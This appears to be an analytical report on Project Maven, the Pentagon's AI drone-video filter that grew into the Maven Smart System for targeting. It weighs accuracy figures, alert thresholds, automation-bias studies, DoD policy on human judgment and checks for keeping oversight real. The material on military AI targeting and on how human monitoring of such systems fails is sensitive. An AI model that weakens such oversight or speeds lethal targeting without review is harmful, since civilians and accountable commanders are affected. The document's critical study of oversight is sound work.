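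The location matters because users reacted so differently. Allen, writing within weeks of the deployment, reported that military intelligence users were giving the technology "strong praise", and he called Maven's success "frankly incredible". But Manson heard that in Somalia the boxes flickered and the software was "picking up everything", so the operators found it distracting and soon stopped using it. Kraus quotes her as writing that it "may as well have been in a closet". On the radio, she said the early errors led to "fury and a lack of take up".

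Some analysts may have liked Maven in one place while others hated it elsewhere. I would trust Manson's account of Somalia, because it comes partly from people who worked on Maven and had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. The praise Allen reported came before users had much experience with Maven, and he didn't name the people who gave it.

Some of the trouble in Somalia came from outside the detector. The team had to install new software on old military computers without cloud computing, and each system had its own security rules and approval process. Cukor told his people not to break the law, but he was less concerned about breaking policy. Even a perfect model would have been of little use if it didn't work properly with the program analysts used to watch the video.

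"Picking up everything" suggests that the detection threshold was too low, or that the display showed types of object nobody had asked for. An engineer might welcome a detector that marks every person and vehicle in view because it misses little, but even correct boxes around everyone else are clutter for an operator following one man through a market.

Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside the operators. He helped with their ordinary work, persuaded them to switch the software back on and adjusted how it displayed its detections. By Manson's account, even the man whose job was to promote Maven had stopped believing it would work. During a live raid, however, the algorithm marked a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen.

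That case is good evidence that the software could find something people had missed, which is the main reason to use it as a second check. It doesn't show that the software rarely missed people, because nobody knows how many others both it and the screeners failed to see. Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus, and Manson says the system remained "extremely shonky" for years.

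The Pentagon expanded Maven to more than 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan, without waiting for the filter to improve. Many of the intended users were still reluctant to use it.

### The public accuracy figures

In 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of Maven and human analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a short summary of Bloomberg's article, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Airwars gives the lowest accuracy figure, below 30 percent. The table lists these figures alongside the earlier ones.

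| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ScanEagle video, a few days into the 2017 trial | About 60% of identifications correct | Government Executive |
| The same trial, just over a week in, after several updates | About 80% correct | Government Executive |
| Drone video in the early Somalia period | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Tests alongside 18th Airborne Corps analysts, reported in 2024 | Maven about 60%, people 84% | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
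| Desert terrain after changes in the weather, no date given | Can fall below 30% | Airwars |

The tests in the table probably involved different objects, cameras and places, so the results don't establish that Maven's accuracy rose to 80 percent in 2017 and then fell to 60 percent by 2024. Other publications also give the 80 percent figure, including Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, but that article takes it from the same 2017 report, so it isn't a second measurement.

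The 2017 figures could be consistent with Kraus. In the worked example, the looser filter finds 80 percent of the real clips, but five-sixths of its alerts are false. Similarly, if "80 percent" was the share of real objects that Maven found, more than half of its detections could easily have been wrong. But Government Executive's wording sounds more like the share of labels that were right, in which case the two results conflict unless they come from different places.

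An average over all classes can also hide poor accuracy on some of them. Buildings are large and don't move, so they should be much easier to identify than people. A model that correctly identified nearly every building but only half the people might still score 80 percent if there were enough buildings.

The comparison with the Army's analysts probably applies more to satellite pictures than to drone video. The summary describes Maven mainly as a system for satellite data, and the 18th Airborne Corps had been testing it that way since 2020. In one exercise that summer, a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). An old tank on a training range is a fairly easy target. The summary doesn't say what kind of object was used in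 the 60 percent test, how many images there were or how long the analysts had for each one. If Maven needed a second and the analysts needed ten minutes, the speed might justify the lower score.

Even if both percentages measure recall on the same images, what they imply depends on how people use the software. Suppose, for simplicity, that Maven's mistakes are unrelated to the analysts'.

- If analysts examine every image and Maven gives them a second opinion, they miss an object only when both fail, which happens 6 percent of the time. Together they find 94 percent.
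- If Maven filters the images first and analysts see only what it selects, an object has to get past both. Together they find about 50 percent.

In practice, people and software would miss some of the same things, such as a truck under a tree, so both results would be closer to the individual scores. The order still makes a large difference, because a mediocre detector could help a team that still watches everything but harm one that has stopped watching. The person in the bushes in Somalia is an example of the first arrangement, since human screeners were also following the video.

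Airwars' figure of below 30 percent, which it applies to deserts like western Iraq where the weather can change the landscape abruptly, is the hardest to interpret. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate drops in other environments. Both could be true if a sandstorm or a flood makes a desert look unfamiliar, but one of them may have the conditions wrong. Either way, conditions seem able to halve the 60 percent score.

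*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, recounts an often-repeated story about Maven's speed. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when a shepherd walked into view. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, but still prevented the strike. When the military later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. Manson's shorter version on the radio could give the impression that the software prevented the strike.

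The test is still impressive, because 40 seconds is a long time just before a missile launch. However, the video was chosen because the analyst had been slow, so the software had a good chance of looking better. A fair comparison would include cases in which the analyst was quick and the software detected nothing. It would also count how many trees and rocks Maven marked as people in the same video.

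More recent evidence is mixed. Engineers used a huge new collection of images to adapt Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships from drones. In the summer of 2025, officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the software could sometimes identify a Chinese destroyer. But Manson concludes that automatic target recognition on these drones has not been successful. The algorithms arrived late and were hard to install on aircraft and boats from different manufacturers, and some manufacturers preferred their own software. Spray on the lens of a small drone boat could also make the algorithm lose track of a ship, even on the open sea, where there are few other objects to confuse it with.

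### What the Pentagon has kept to itself

According to Kraus, Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests since soon after the Google protest in 2018. He also describes its budget as classified, although the Pentagon published a request in February 2019 for about $221 million in development money for the following fiscal year.

That budget document lists time, money, realism, fidelity and transition as examples of performance measures. None of them sets a target for recall or false alarms. The document defines "fidelity" as ensuring "unity of efforts" across the defence intelligence agencies, and "realism" as a consolidated intelligence picture that helps commanders make faster and better decisions. The list is explicitly incomplete, so Maven's testers may well have had accuracy targets that the Pentagon left out.

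The Maven Smart System is the software that now combines Maven's detections with other data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that officials and companies are now sharing more about the system than ever, including video demonstrations. A demonstration can show what an alert looks like and what an operator can do with it, but not how often the alerts are right, because the presenter chooses the example.

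To judge the filter, an outsider would need its recall and its number of false alarms per hour at the threshold the military uses, broken down by object class, by day and night, and by whether the location was in the training data. None of the published percentages comes with this information. A single average would hide important differences in performance. A detector that finds 95 percent of trucks by day and 40 percent of people at night could be excellent for one mission and dangerous for another.

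The accounts of Maven's deployments also don't mention anyone regularly checking a random sample of the video the filter hadn't flagged. The military may have done this in secret. If it hasn't, even people with access to the classified test results know only how Maven performs on footage that somebody has already searched, and they can only guess what it misses in the rest.

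## Which judgments do people still make, and which does the filter make?

People still choose where a drone flies, work out what a detection means and decide whether to strike. When software searches the footage, it selects what people look at based on choices that officials, labellers and engineers made earlier, often by months. The analyst on shift usually can't see or change those choices. This isn't necessarily a loss, because often nobody would have searched the footage otherwise.

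### The case for letting software search

Shanahan, Maven's director, made the founders' case at an Nvidia event in Washington in late 2017. According to AIwire's *Algorithms at War*, he said that analysts staring at screens were doing the same job as the photographic interpreters of the Second World War. He also said, "We can't possibly exploit the data". He wanted machines to do what they do well and people to do "what only humans can do", which is to interpret the video.

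Gregory Allen, who later worked under Shanahan at the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, made the same case in more detail. He wrote in 2017 that most imagery analysis was tedious work in which people counted cars or individuals on a screen and typed the totals into PowerPoint or Excel. Even a team working around the clock could analyse only a fraction of one drone's data, and most of the rest disappeared without anyone looking at it. Allen didn't expect Maven to pay for itself by saving the salaries of the thousands of people who did this work, because he thought the military had plenty of more valuable analysis for them to do.

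The case for a filter is very strong when nobody would otherwise watch the footage. An analyst can't judge video he never sees, so even a filter that finds only half the trucks in it still shows him some of them. Software also applies the same test after ten hours as it does in the first minute, while the volunteers in Mackworth's clock experiment were already missing more signals after half an hour.

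The argument is weaker for live feeds. Allen's claim that most of the data went unseen is hard to reconcile with evidence that Air Force analysts watched nearly all the live Predator and Reaper video around 2010, though he may have been counting other sensors too. When someone is already watching a feed, a filter adds oversight only if that person keeps watching.

Allen also reports that outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem where lives weren't at stake and occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous. He thought counting cars met these conditions. But he warned in the same article that drone footage can be used to decide whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. Counting can be hard to separate from that decision. In Uruzgan, a count of the men in three vehicles became part of the case for the strike.

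### The case that searching is already a judgment

Critics argue that searching video, like interpreting it, requires judgment. Somebody has to decide what is worth finding before the search begins, and that decision limits what everyone else gets to interpret.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, uses Maven as her main case in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020). She argues that military language conflates two kinds of accuracy: whether a weapon hits its intended target, and whether that target is legitimate. Better software can improve the first without improving the second. For example, a detector might recognise white pickup trucks almost perfectly, but the trucks were of interest only because people associated them with ISIS.

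Suchman had made a more specific prediction in 2018, in an open letter she wrote with Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro to support Google's protesting employees. More than 1,000 academics signed it. The three writers expected that commanders would be tempted to reduce or remove human review once they considered object recognition reliable. This danger would grow as the software improved, so the filter's early failures do not count against the prediction.

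The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay draw a distinction in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that helps clarify the dispute. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a shape is a truck. By judgment they mean deciding what matters and how much. They argue that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier, which is close to Shanahan's view. But on their definition, deciding how bad it is to miss a truck is also a judgment, and someone has to make it before the filter can run. That judgment passes from the analyst to whoever sets up the software.

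Analysts may also lose the job of interpreting what the filter detects. In her interview with Hendrix, Manson says that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass military intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations. Shanahan's argument depends on analysts using the time they save to work out what a detection means. If the detection goes straight to the people planning an operation, they may act on it before an analyst has interpreted it, though they could still consult one if they saw a reason to.

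### Four decisions that come before the alert

The judgments that have moved are easier to assess one at a time. The table sets out where each one went.

| Decision | Who makes it | When | Can an analyst see it? | Can an analyst contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which classes of object exist | Maven's managers, with advice from users | Before labelling | Partly, from the names on the boxes | By asking for a new class, which takes new images and retraining |
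| What a doubtful training image shows | Labellers and whoever instructs them | Before training | No | Indirectly, by correcting wrong labels on screen |
| Where the alert threshold sits | Not public | After training, and possibly during a mission | Only if the display shows it | Only if the software lets users change it |
| How the screen presents an alert | Developers, with advice from users | Before use, with later changes | Yes | Yes, by asking for changes or switching it off |

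An analyst can complain when the software labels a tree as a person. But if the software's list of classes doesn't include motorbikes, he may not see an error to complain about, because footage of a motorbike doesn't reach him. Senior officers got the models retrained overnight during the invasion of Ukraine, but an airman on a night shift probably couldn't arrange that.

The list also becomes easier to dispute as its terms become less concrete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, describes Maven as helping to direct analysts to "abnormal or significant activity". Most people would agree on whether a picture contains a truck, but whether the truck is abnormal depends on what the software compares it with. Forty vehicles in a village might be alarming on most days but ordinary on market day, so somebody has to decide whether the comparison accounts for market days.

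Labelling can hide disagreement. Suppose two of three labellers call an object a rifle and the third calls it a shovel. If the majority decides, the training data will record only a rifle. Engineers can instead train the detector on the split vote, two-thirds rifle and one-third shovel, which tends to produce less confident scores. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published how Maven's labellers settled such cases. An analyst who sees "weapon, 0.85" can't tell whether the people who labelled similar images agreed.

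The alert threshold can be calculated from a value judgment about how harmful a missed object is compared with a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a detection is real, *M* the harm of missing a real object and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Hiding the detection has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and showing it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Showing it is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

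Whoever sets the threshold at 0.8 treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. This might be reasonable for a first search of a huge archive, but it would be very hard to defend to a patrol relying on a live feed. Setting it at 0.05 treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Since a detector's scores aren't true probabilities, an engineer who sets the threshold at 0.8 may not know which trade-off he has chosen. The arithmetic supports the geographer Louise Amoore's argument in *Cloud Ethics* (2020) that adjusting a threshold is an ethical and political act, even if the engineer thinks of it as tuning.

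How an alert is presented is the decision that the person on shift can judge best. Marking a box "weapon, 0.55" instead of just "weapon" shows the analyst how doubtful the same detection is. The operators in Somalia could tell that Maven's flickering boxes were getting in the way because they were watching the video themselves. Someone who received only a list of alerts would find it harder to notice a problem.

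### Human triage also left footage unseen

Before Maven, commanders decided which valleys drones would not observe, and supervisors decided which footage could wait, some of which may never have been watched. Analysts later in the process had little chance to contest these choices either, and I doubt many supervisors wrote down their reasons.

In some ways a filter is better than a supervisor at deciding which video to set aside. A supervisor usually sets aside an hour of video without having seen it, while the software at least processes every frame first. Engineers can also test a filter at several thresholds on the same footage, whereas they can't rerun a supervisor's decision to check whether fatigue affected it. If they add a class for motorbikes, they can run the new version on last year's archive to find out what the old one missed.

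A supervisor knows things the video doesn't show. He may have heard that an informant expects a delivery that evening, so he assigns an analyst to watch a road that has been empty all week. A colleague can ask him why, and he can change his mind within seconds.

Supervisors also make different mistakes. Suppose a courier on a motorbike passes under ten flights, and each flight's supervisor has a 50 percent chance of setting that stretch of video aside. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten set it aside is about one in 1,000. A filter that can't recognise motorbikes will leave him out all ten times. Supervisors who trained at the same school don't choose fully independently, so the chance would be higher than one in 1,000, but their errors should still vary more than those of a single program.

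This matters more as a filter spreads, because all the sites that use the same model share its blind spots.

### Do people notice what the software misses?

Psychologists have found, mostly in studies outside the military, that people tend to follow an automated aid, or overlook what it doesn't flag, despite contrary evidence. This tendency, called automation bias, casts doubt on the assumption, shared by Project Maven's founders and critics, that people will keep thinking for themselves once they see an alert.

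Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both parts of this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). In a simulated flight task, 80 students tracked a target while watching gauges for readings that needed a response. Half the students had a computer aid that alerted them to these readings and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

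Students with the aid had the correct information in front of them throughout, but they responded to only about 59 percent of the events that the aid failed to flag. Students without any aid responded to about 97 percent of those events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students who had it followed the recommendation in about 65 percent of cases.

Trained professionals also miss automation failures, as students do in laboratory studies. Mosier and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that they missed roughly 55 percent of the automation failures that nothing prompted them to notice. Experience didn't prevent these errors. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, which suggests that it matters whether an analyst feels responsible for what the filter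 leaves out.

Radiologists are probably a closer match for drone analysts, because they search images for small, rare things. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) gave 20 breast-screening readers 60 sets of mammograms and software that marked suspicious areas. Another 19 readers examined the same cases without the software. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software handled wrongly. The readers with the software found fewer cancers overall, and the gap was widest for the cancers the software had failed to mark.

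Software can also lead experts away from a correct answer. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced groups both gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

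The best-known experiment with a military task is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After making a first choice, some participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. Based on who changed their answers, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

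The participants were members of the public who had no training in identifying aircraft and faced no consequences for mistakes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to analysts. The shape of the curve is still a warning for the military, because a short introductory course might move people from distrust to over-reliance.

A recent medical trial gives some support to that worry. In a preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult a language model's recommendations. Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored about 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received errors in half the cases scored about 73 percent. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.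 Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants troops to learn to recognise when they shouldn't default to a machine's judgment, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). That is sensible, but the doctors in the trial had received much the same training.

How strongly this applies to Maven depends on how good the filter is. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) reviewed earlier experiments and estimated that an aid is worse than none if it is right less than about 70 percent of the time. People may stop using an aid that poor, as the operators in Somalia did. Automation bias should become a bigger problem once the filter is good enough that people trust it and stop looking for the few things it misses.

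Drone analysts also differ from the people in these studies. They work in teams, watch moving images, and may not find out for months, if ever, whether they were right. Teamwork might help them, but late or missing feedback probably hurts.

The larger difference is that everyone in these experiments could see the evidence the aid had missed. An analyst watching a live feed with boxes drawn on it can too. But an analyst who sees only the flagged clips from an archive can't find a truck in a clip the filter didn't flag, even if he has no automation bias.

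### Does the Pentagon's rule on human judgment cover a filter?

The Pentagon's main policy on human judgment is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which Deputy Secretary Ash Carter signed in 2012 and the department revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. It also doesn't require a person to approve every target, and the word "appropriate" is open to broad interpretation.

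The directive is more specific about testing. According to a Department of Defense summary, a weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who use it must follow the law of war. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that the procedures are meant to ensure that operators can shut a weapon down and that enemies can't easily manipulate it. Many of these requirements would be just as useful for an intelligence filter.

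The directive's tests don't seem to apply to a filter. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. The ScanEagle drones that supplied Maven's first video were unarmed, and a program that draws boxes on video on a ground computer isn't a weapon. So the filter can determine which people an analyst sees, and the analyst's report can lead to a strike, without the filter having to pass those tests.

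A detector that falls outside the directive when it runs on a laptop could be covered if engineers built it into an armed drone, even though it would miss the same people in both places. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds possible targets and points them out to an operator, who then selects which to attack. In July 2017 Cukor said that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", AIwire reports. If he meant this literally, he was describing something the directive would cover.

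The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July while the update was pending, argues that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The requirements described here are those of the 2023 version of the directive.

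Gallego wrote his letter a week after the memorandum. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons and by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", which are much closer to what Maven does. He also asked who was responsible for reducing harm to civilians from such systems, and wanted answers by 26 June.

The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine, which governs how the military chooses what to attack and so is closer to Maven's work than the weapons directive is. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, says officials approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, while a new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

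The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Still, the new chapter would give people the role they performed worst in the experiments, which is monitoring the software. Instead of needing a reason to start an action, they would have to notice that something is wrong while the software carries on. Suchman, Irani and Asaro predicted a shift in this direction in 2018, but the chapter is about the future and doesn't prove that commanders have already made that shift.

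Congress may write the directive's main phrase into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the yearly defence bill that would require commanders and operators to keep ultimate human responsibility for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. A rule about planning would cover some software that the directive doesn't, but a filter that only chooses which video an analyst watches might fall outside both.

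### Checks that would keep the oversight real

The most direct check is to have people watch some of the footage that the filter didn't flag. Finding misses in a random sample takes a lot of work because they are rare. Supervisors could find more with the same effort by starting with the clips that scored just below the threshold. If six of the ten missed objects in the earlier example were among the 500 highest-scoring unflagged clips, reviewers could find all six in just over eight hours.

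They would also need a smaller random sample, because an object with no class of its own may get no score, and looking just below the threshold would then miss it.

Airport X-ray software sometimes inserts an image of a gun or a knife into the picture of a real bag, and supervisors record whether the screener spots it. An intelligence unit could test its filter and analysts together in a similar way, by mixing old clips with known contents into the day's archived footage. This would be too dangerous on a live feed, where someone might act on a test clip before learning what it was.

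A unit should also record overrides, meaning every alert an analyst rejects and every object an analyst reports without an alert. These records are most useful alongside an independent estimate of the filter's errors. At the looser threshold in the earlier example, 199 of 239 alerts were false. If analysts rejected only 20 percent of the alerts, or about 48, they would have accepted at least 151 false ones. Without the error estimate, a supervisor might think the low rejection rate meant the filter was working well.

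One analyst could watch a small share of live video without the boxes while a colleague watched the same video with them. Comparing their reports would show what the boxes helped people find and what they led people to overlook. This would require an extra analyst for those hours, a drawback for a tool meant to save analysts' time. Keeping a dated record of the class list, the labelling instructions and the threshold, with the name of the official who approved each, would take almost no effort, and analysts could use it to see whom to complain to.

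It isn't clear that Maven's users do any of this regularly. Analysts' corrections during the first deployment were a check on false alarms, but when the filter missed a truck, there was no label to correct.

A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", including verification and real-time monitoring. The tenets are not limited to weapons, but they are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

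GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance data. Officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may not have addressed these questions yet. KJZZ doesn't name the projects, so the answers can't be taken as a description of Maven.

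The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help such teams, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, when the department reported 378 uses of AI. Military Times reports that the council where different parts of the department discuss these problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and define the council's role, but had not carried them out by 22 October. In January, Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

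## What was the saved time used for?

Maven's largest reported gains are in targeting, where a small team can now choose and assign targets much faster. No published data show that drone video analysts spend less time at their screens, or that anyone used saved time to examine each target more closely. Commanders' stated goals and the few numbers officers have given suggest that most of the new capacity went into handling more targets. The pace of American strikes on Iran in 2026 is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the military had planned many of those strikes long before.

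### How a video filter became a targeting system

After Google left, the defence contractor ECS Federal brought other software companies into Maven and dropped some over time. Palantir was at first one of many. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Palantir came to share the lead role with ECS as it became the main supplier of the user interface and of the software that passes tasks from one person to the next.

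The product was the Maven Smart System. When the detector marks an object in a drone or satellite picture, such as a vehicle, the user can turn it into a proposed target. The software then ranks the available aircraft and artillery by distance, fuel and time to strike, and someone with the authority orders the attack. Afterwards, analysts use new footage to judge the damage. Maven's original video filter covers only the first of these steps.

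The Army initially assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven. But Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and he found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice. Its commander, General Michael Kurilla, and an artillery officer, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, wanted AI to help direct the corps's fire. In exercises called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practised finding targets, locating them, removing the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and firing, first in simulations and later with live rounds. Developers worked beside them and revised the software in 90-day cycles.

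Probasco reports that this change of direction took technology and funding away from intelligence analysis, which hurt the intelligence community's plans for the money. Officials therefore moved part of the programme away from analysts' work, regardless of how much time it was saving them. C4ISRNet reported that Kurilla later took the approach to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

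In 2022 the Pentagon began to divide Maven between two organisations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the imagery work, including the computer vision models. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which spreads such software through the Pentagon, managed the text-processing functions and paid for licences for the Maven Smart System, the software that turned detections into targets. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that a stopgap budget was holding up the CDAO's share. The handover ran into 2023.

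In November 2024 Palantir took the next step, announcing that it would bring Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to classified networks, which let users question the system in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. This resembles the archive searching that the Air Force had little time for in 2012. It might be the best use of any spare capacity, though Batir gave no results. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both claims without saying what was timed.

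The number of users grew quickly. The first large Palantir contract for the system, worth up to $480 million, was meant to reach thousands of people at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, in May 2025, the system had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who put the total at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. NATO's own version became fully operational in June (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

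On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a formally approved programme with stable funding, by the end of September. He also moved its oversight from the NGA to the CDAO. In his memo he promised rigorous testing and clear accountability for performance, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that the department had asked for more than $1.5 billion to expand access but had disclosed very little about progress. That article calls Project Maven "now-defunct", while CSIS still uses "Maven" for a wider programme that includes the detectors. This inconsistency matters because people who praise "Maven" often don't specify whether they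 mean the detector or the targeting software.

### Did analysts save any time?

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a public demonstration in March 2026 that Maven began as a way to spare people from staring at a screen for 16 hours a day. He did not say how many of those hours the filter had removed.

The think tank CSIS notes that precise data on the situation before Maven is not public, so nobody outside the military can properly compare it with what came after. CSIS instead cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's imagery. The estimate gives a sense of how much imagery there is, but it doesn't measure anyone's workload, since no one was trying to look at all of it.

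A detector saves analysts time when they can safely stop watching some of the video, or when the software takes over a chore such as counting cars. If they still watch the whole feed, as the screeners in Somalia did, the boxes are one more thing to check. Someone also has to confirm or correct the labels, which is work that didn't exist before. CSIS describes this step as quick and straightforward but doesn't say how long it takes.

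The most specific claim about wasted time concerns a different task, gathering data. Cukor said in March 2026 that before these technologies "we were spending like 3 percent of our time actually analyzing it" and the other 97 percent getting it together. This is a rough recollection, and it isn't clear whose time he meant. The Air Force's video analysts, who had one live feed in front of them, can hardly have spent 97 percent of a shift looking for it. But the figure may well describe staff who had to combine video with radar, intercepts and reports. Stanley says that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and he told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them.

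Putting nine systems on one map would save a lot of time even if the detector found nothing. So some of the speed that officials credit to AI probably comes from ordinary data integration, which was Palantir's business long before Maven.

The people who save this time are often not analysts. Manson told Hendrix that the Maven Smart System is an "intelligence-infused platform used by operators", meaning the staff who plan and direct missions. The Army is preparing a standard eight-hour course for them, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. The course presumably teaches them to use the software rather than interpret imagery, so it doesn't replace an analyst's 44 weeks of training. As a result, many people can now work with detections they were never trained to judge.

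### Twenty people or two thousand?

The best-known measure of saved labour comes from Probasco's brief. According to the brief, the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. A time-critical target is one that may soon move or attack. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history. On its face, the corps needed 99 percent fewer people.

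Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise in June 2023. The brief does not name the interviewees and gives no data on targets per hour, minutes per target or mistakes. Its purpose was to explain how the Army and the companies built the system, but other writers have used it as a test of the system's performance.

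"Matched the performance" could mean that the two teams handled the same number of targets, took the same time on each, or were right equally often. The corps was also shooting at practice targets in exercises, while the 2003 cell faced an enemy who hid and fired back. Twenty years of improvements in satellite links and digital maps would have reduced the staff needed even without AI.

The head counts may not cover the same jobs either. Two thousand people is a lot for a cell, so the figure may include much of the headquarters around it. The 20 soldiers apparently don't include the companies' engineers, the people who label images or the NGA staff who build the models. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, worked on the system. Counting everyone involved would probably give a much smaller ratio than 100 to 1, though even 10 to 1 would be a big change.

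Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated the comparison in 2024, CSIS called it the most striking public measure of the system's gains, and a 2026 report from CSET shortened it to a team of 20 doing what had taken 2,000. They all rely on Probasco's interviews, so the repetition adds no new evidence. No one describes 1,980 people moving to other work, such as checking targets a second time. The two cells belonged to different organisations, and the corps never had 2,000 people in its own cell.

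### Closer checks or more targets?

According to Probasco, Army leaders have said they want the efficiency to let a unit make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, where a decision is either choosing a target or dismissing it. If a cell of 20 people did this, it would have 1,200 person-minutes, or 72 seconds of one person's time per decision.

This average may be misleading, because most detections could be easy to dismiss. If the cell dismissed 900 of them in 30 seconds each, it would have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 100. That is reasonable if the 900 really are easy. But the aim is still to get through more targets, and Probasco reports no corresponding goal for how thoroughly to check them. Kurilla judged the developers by how efficient the targeting became.

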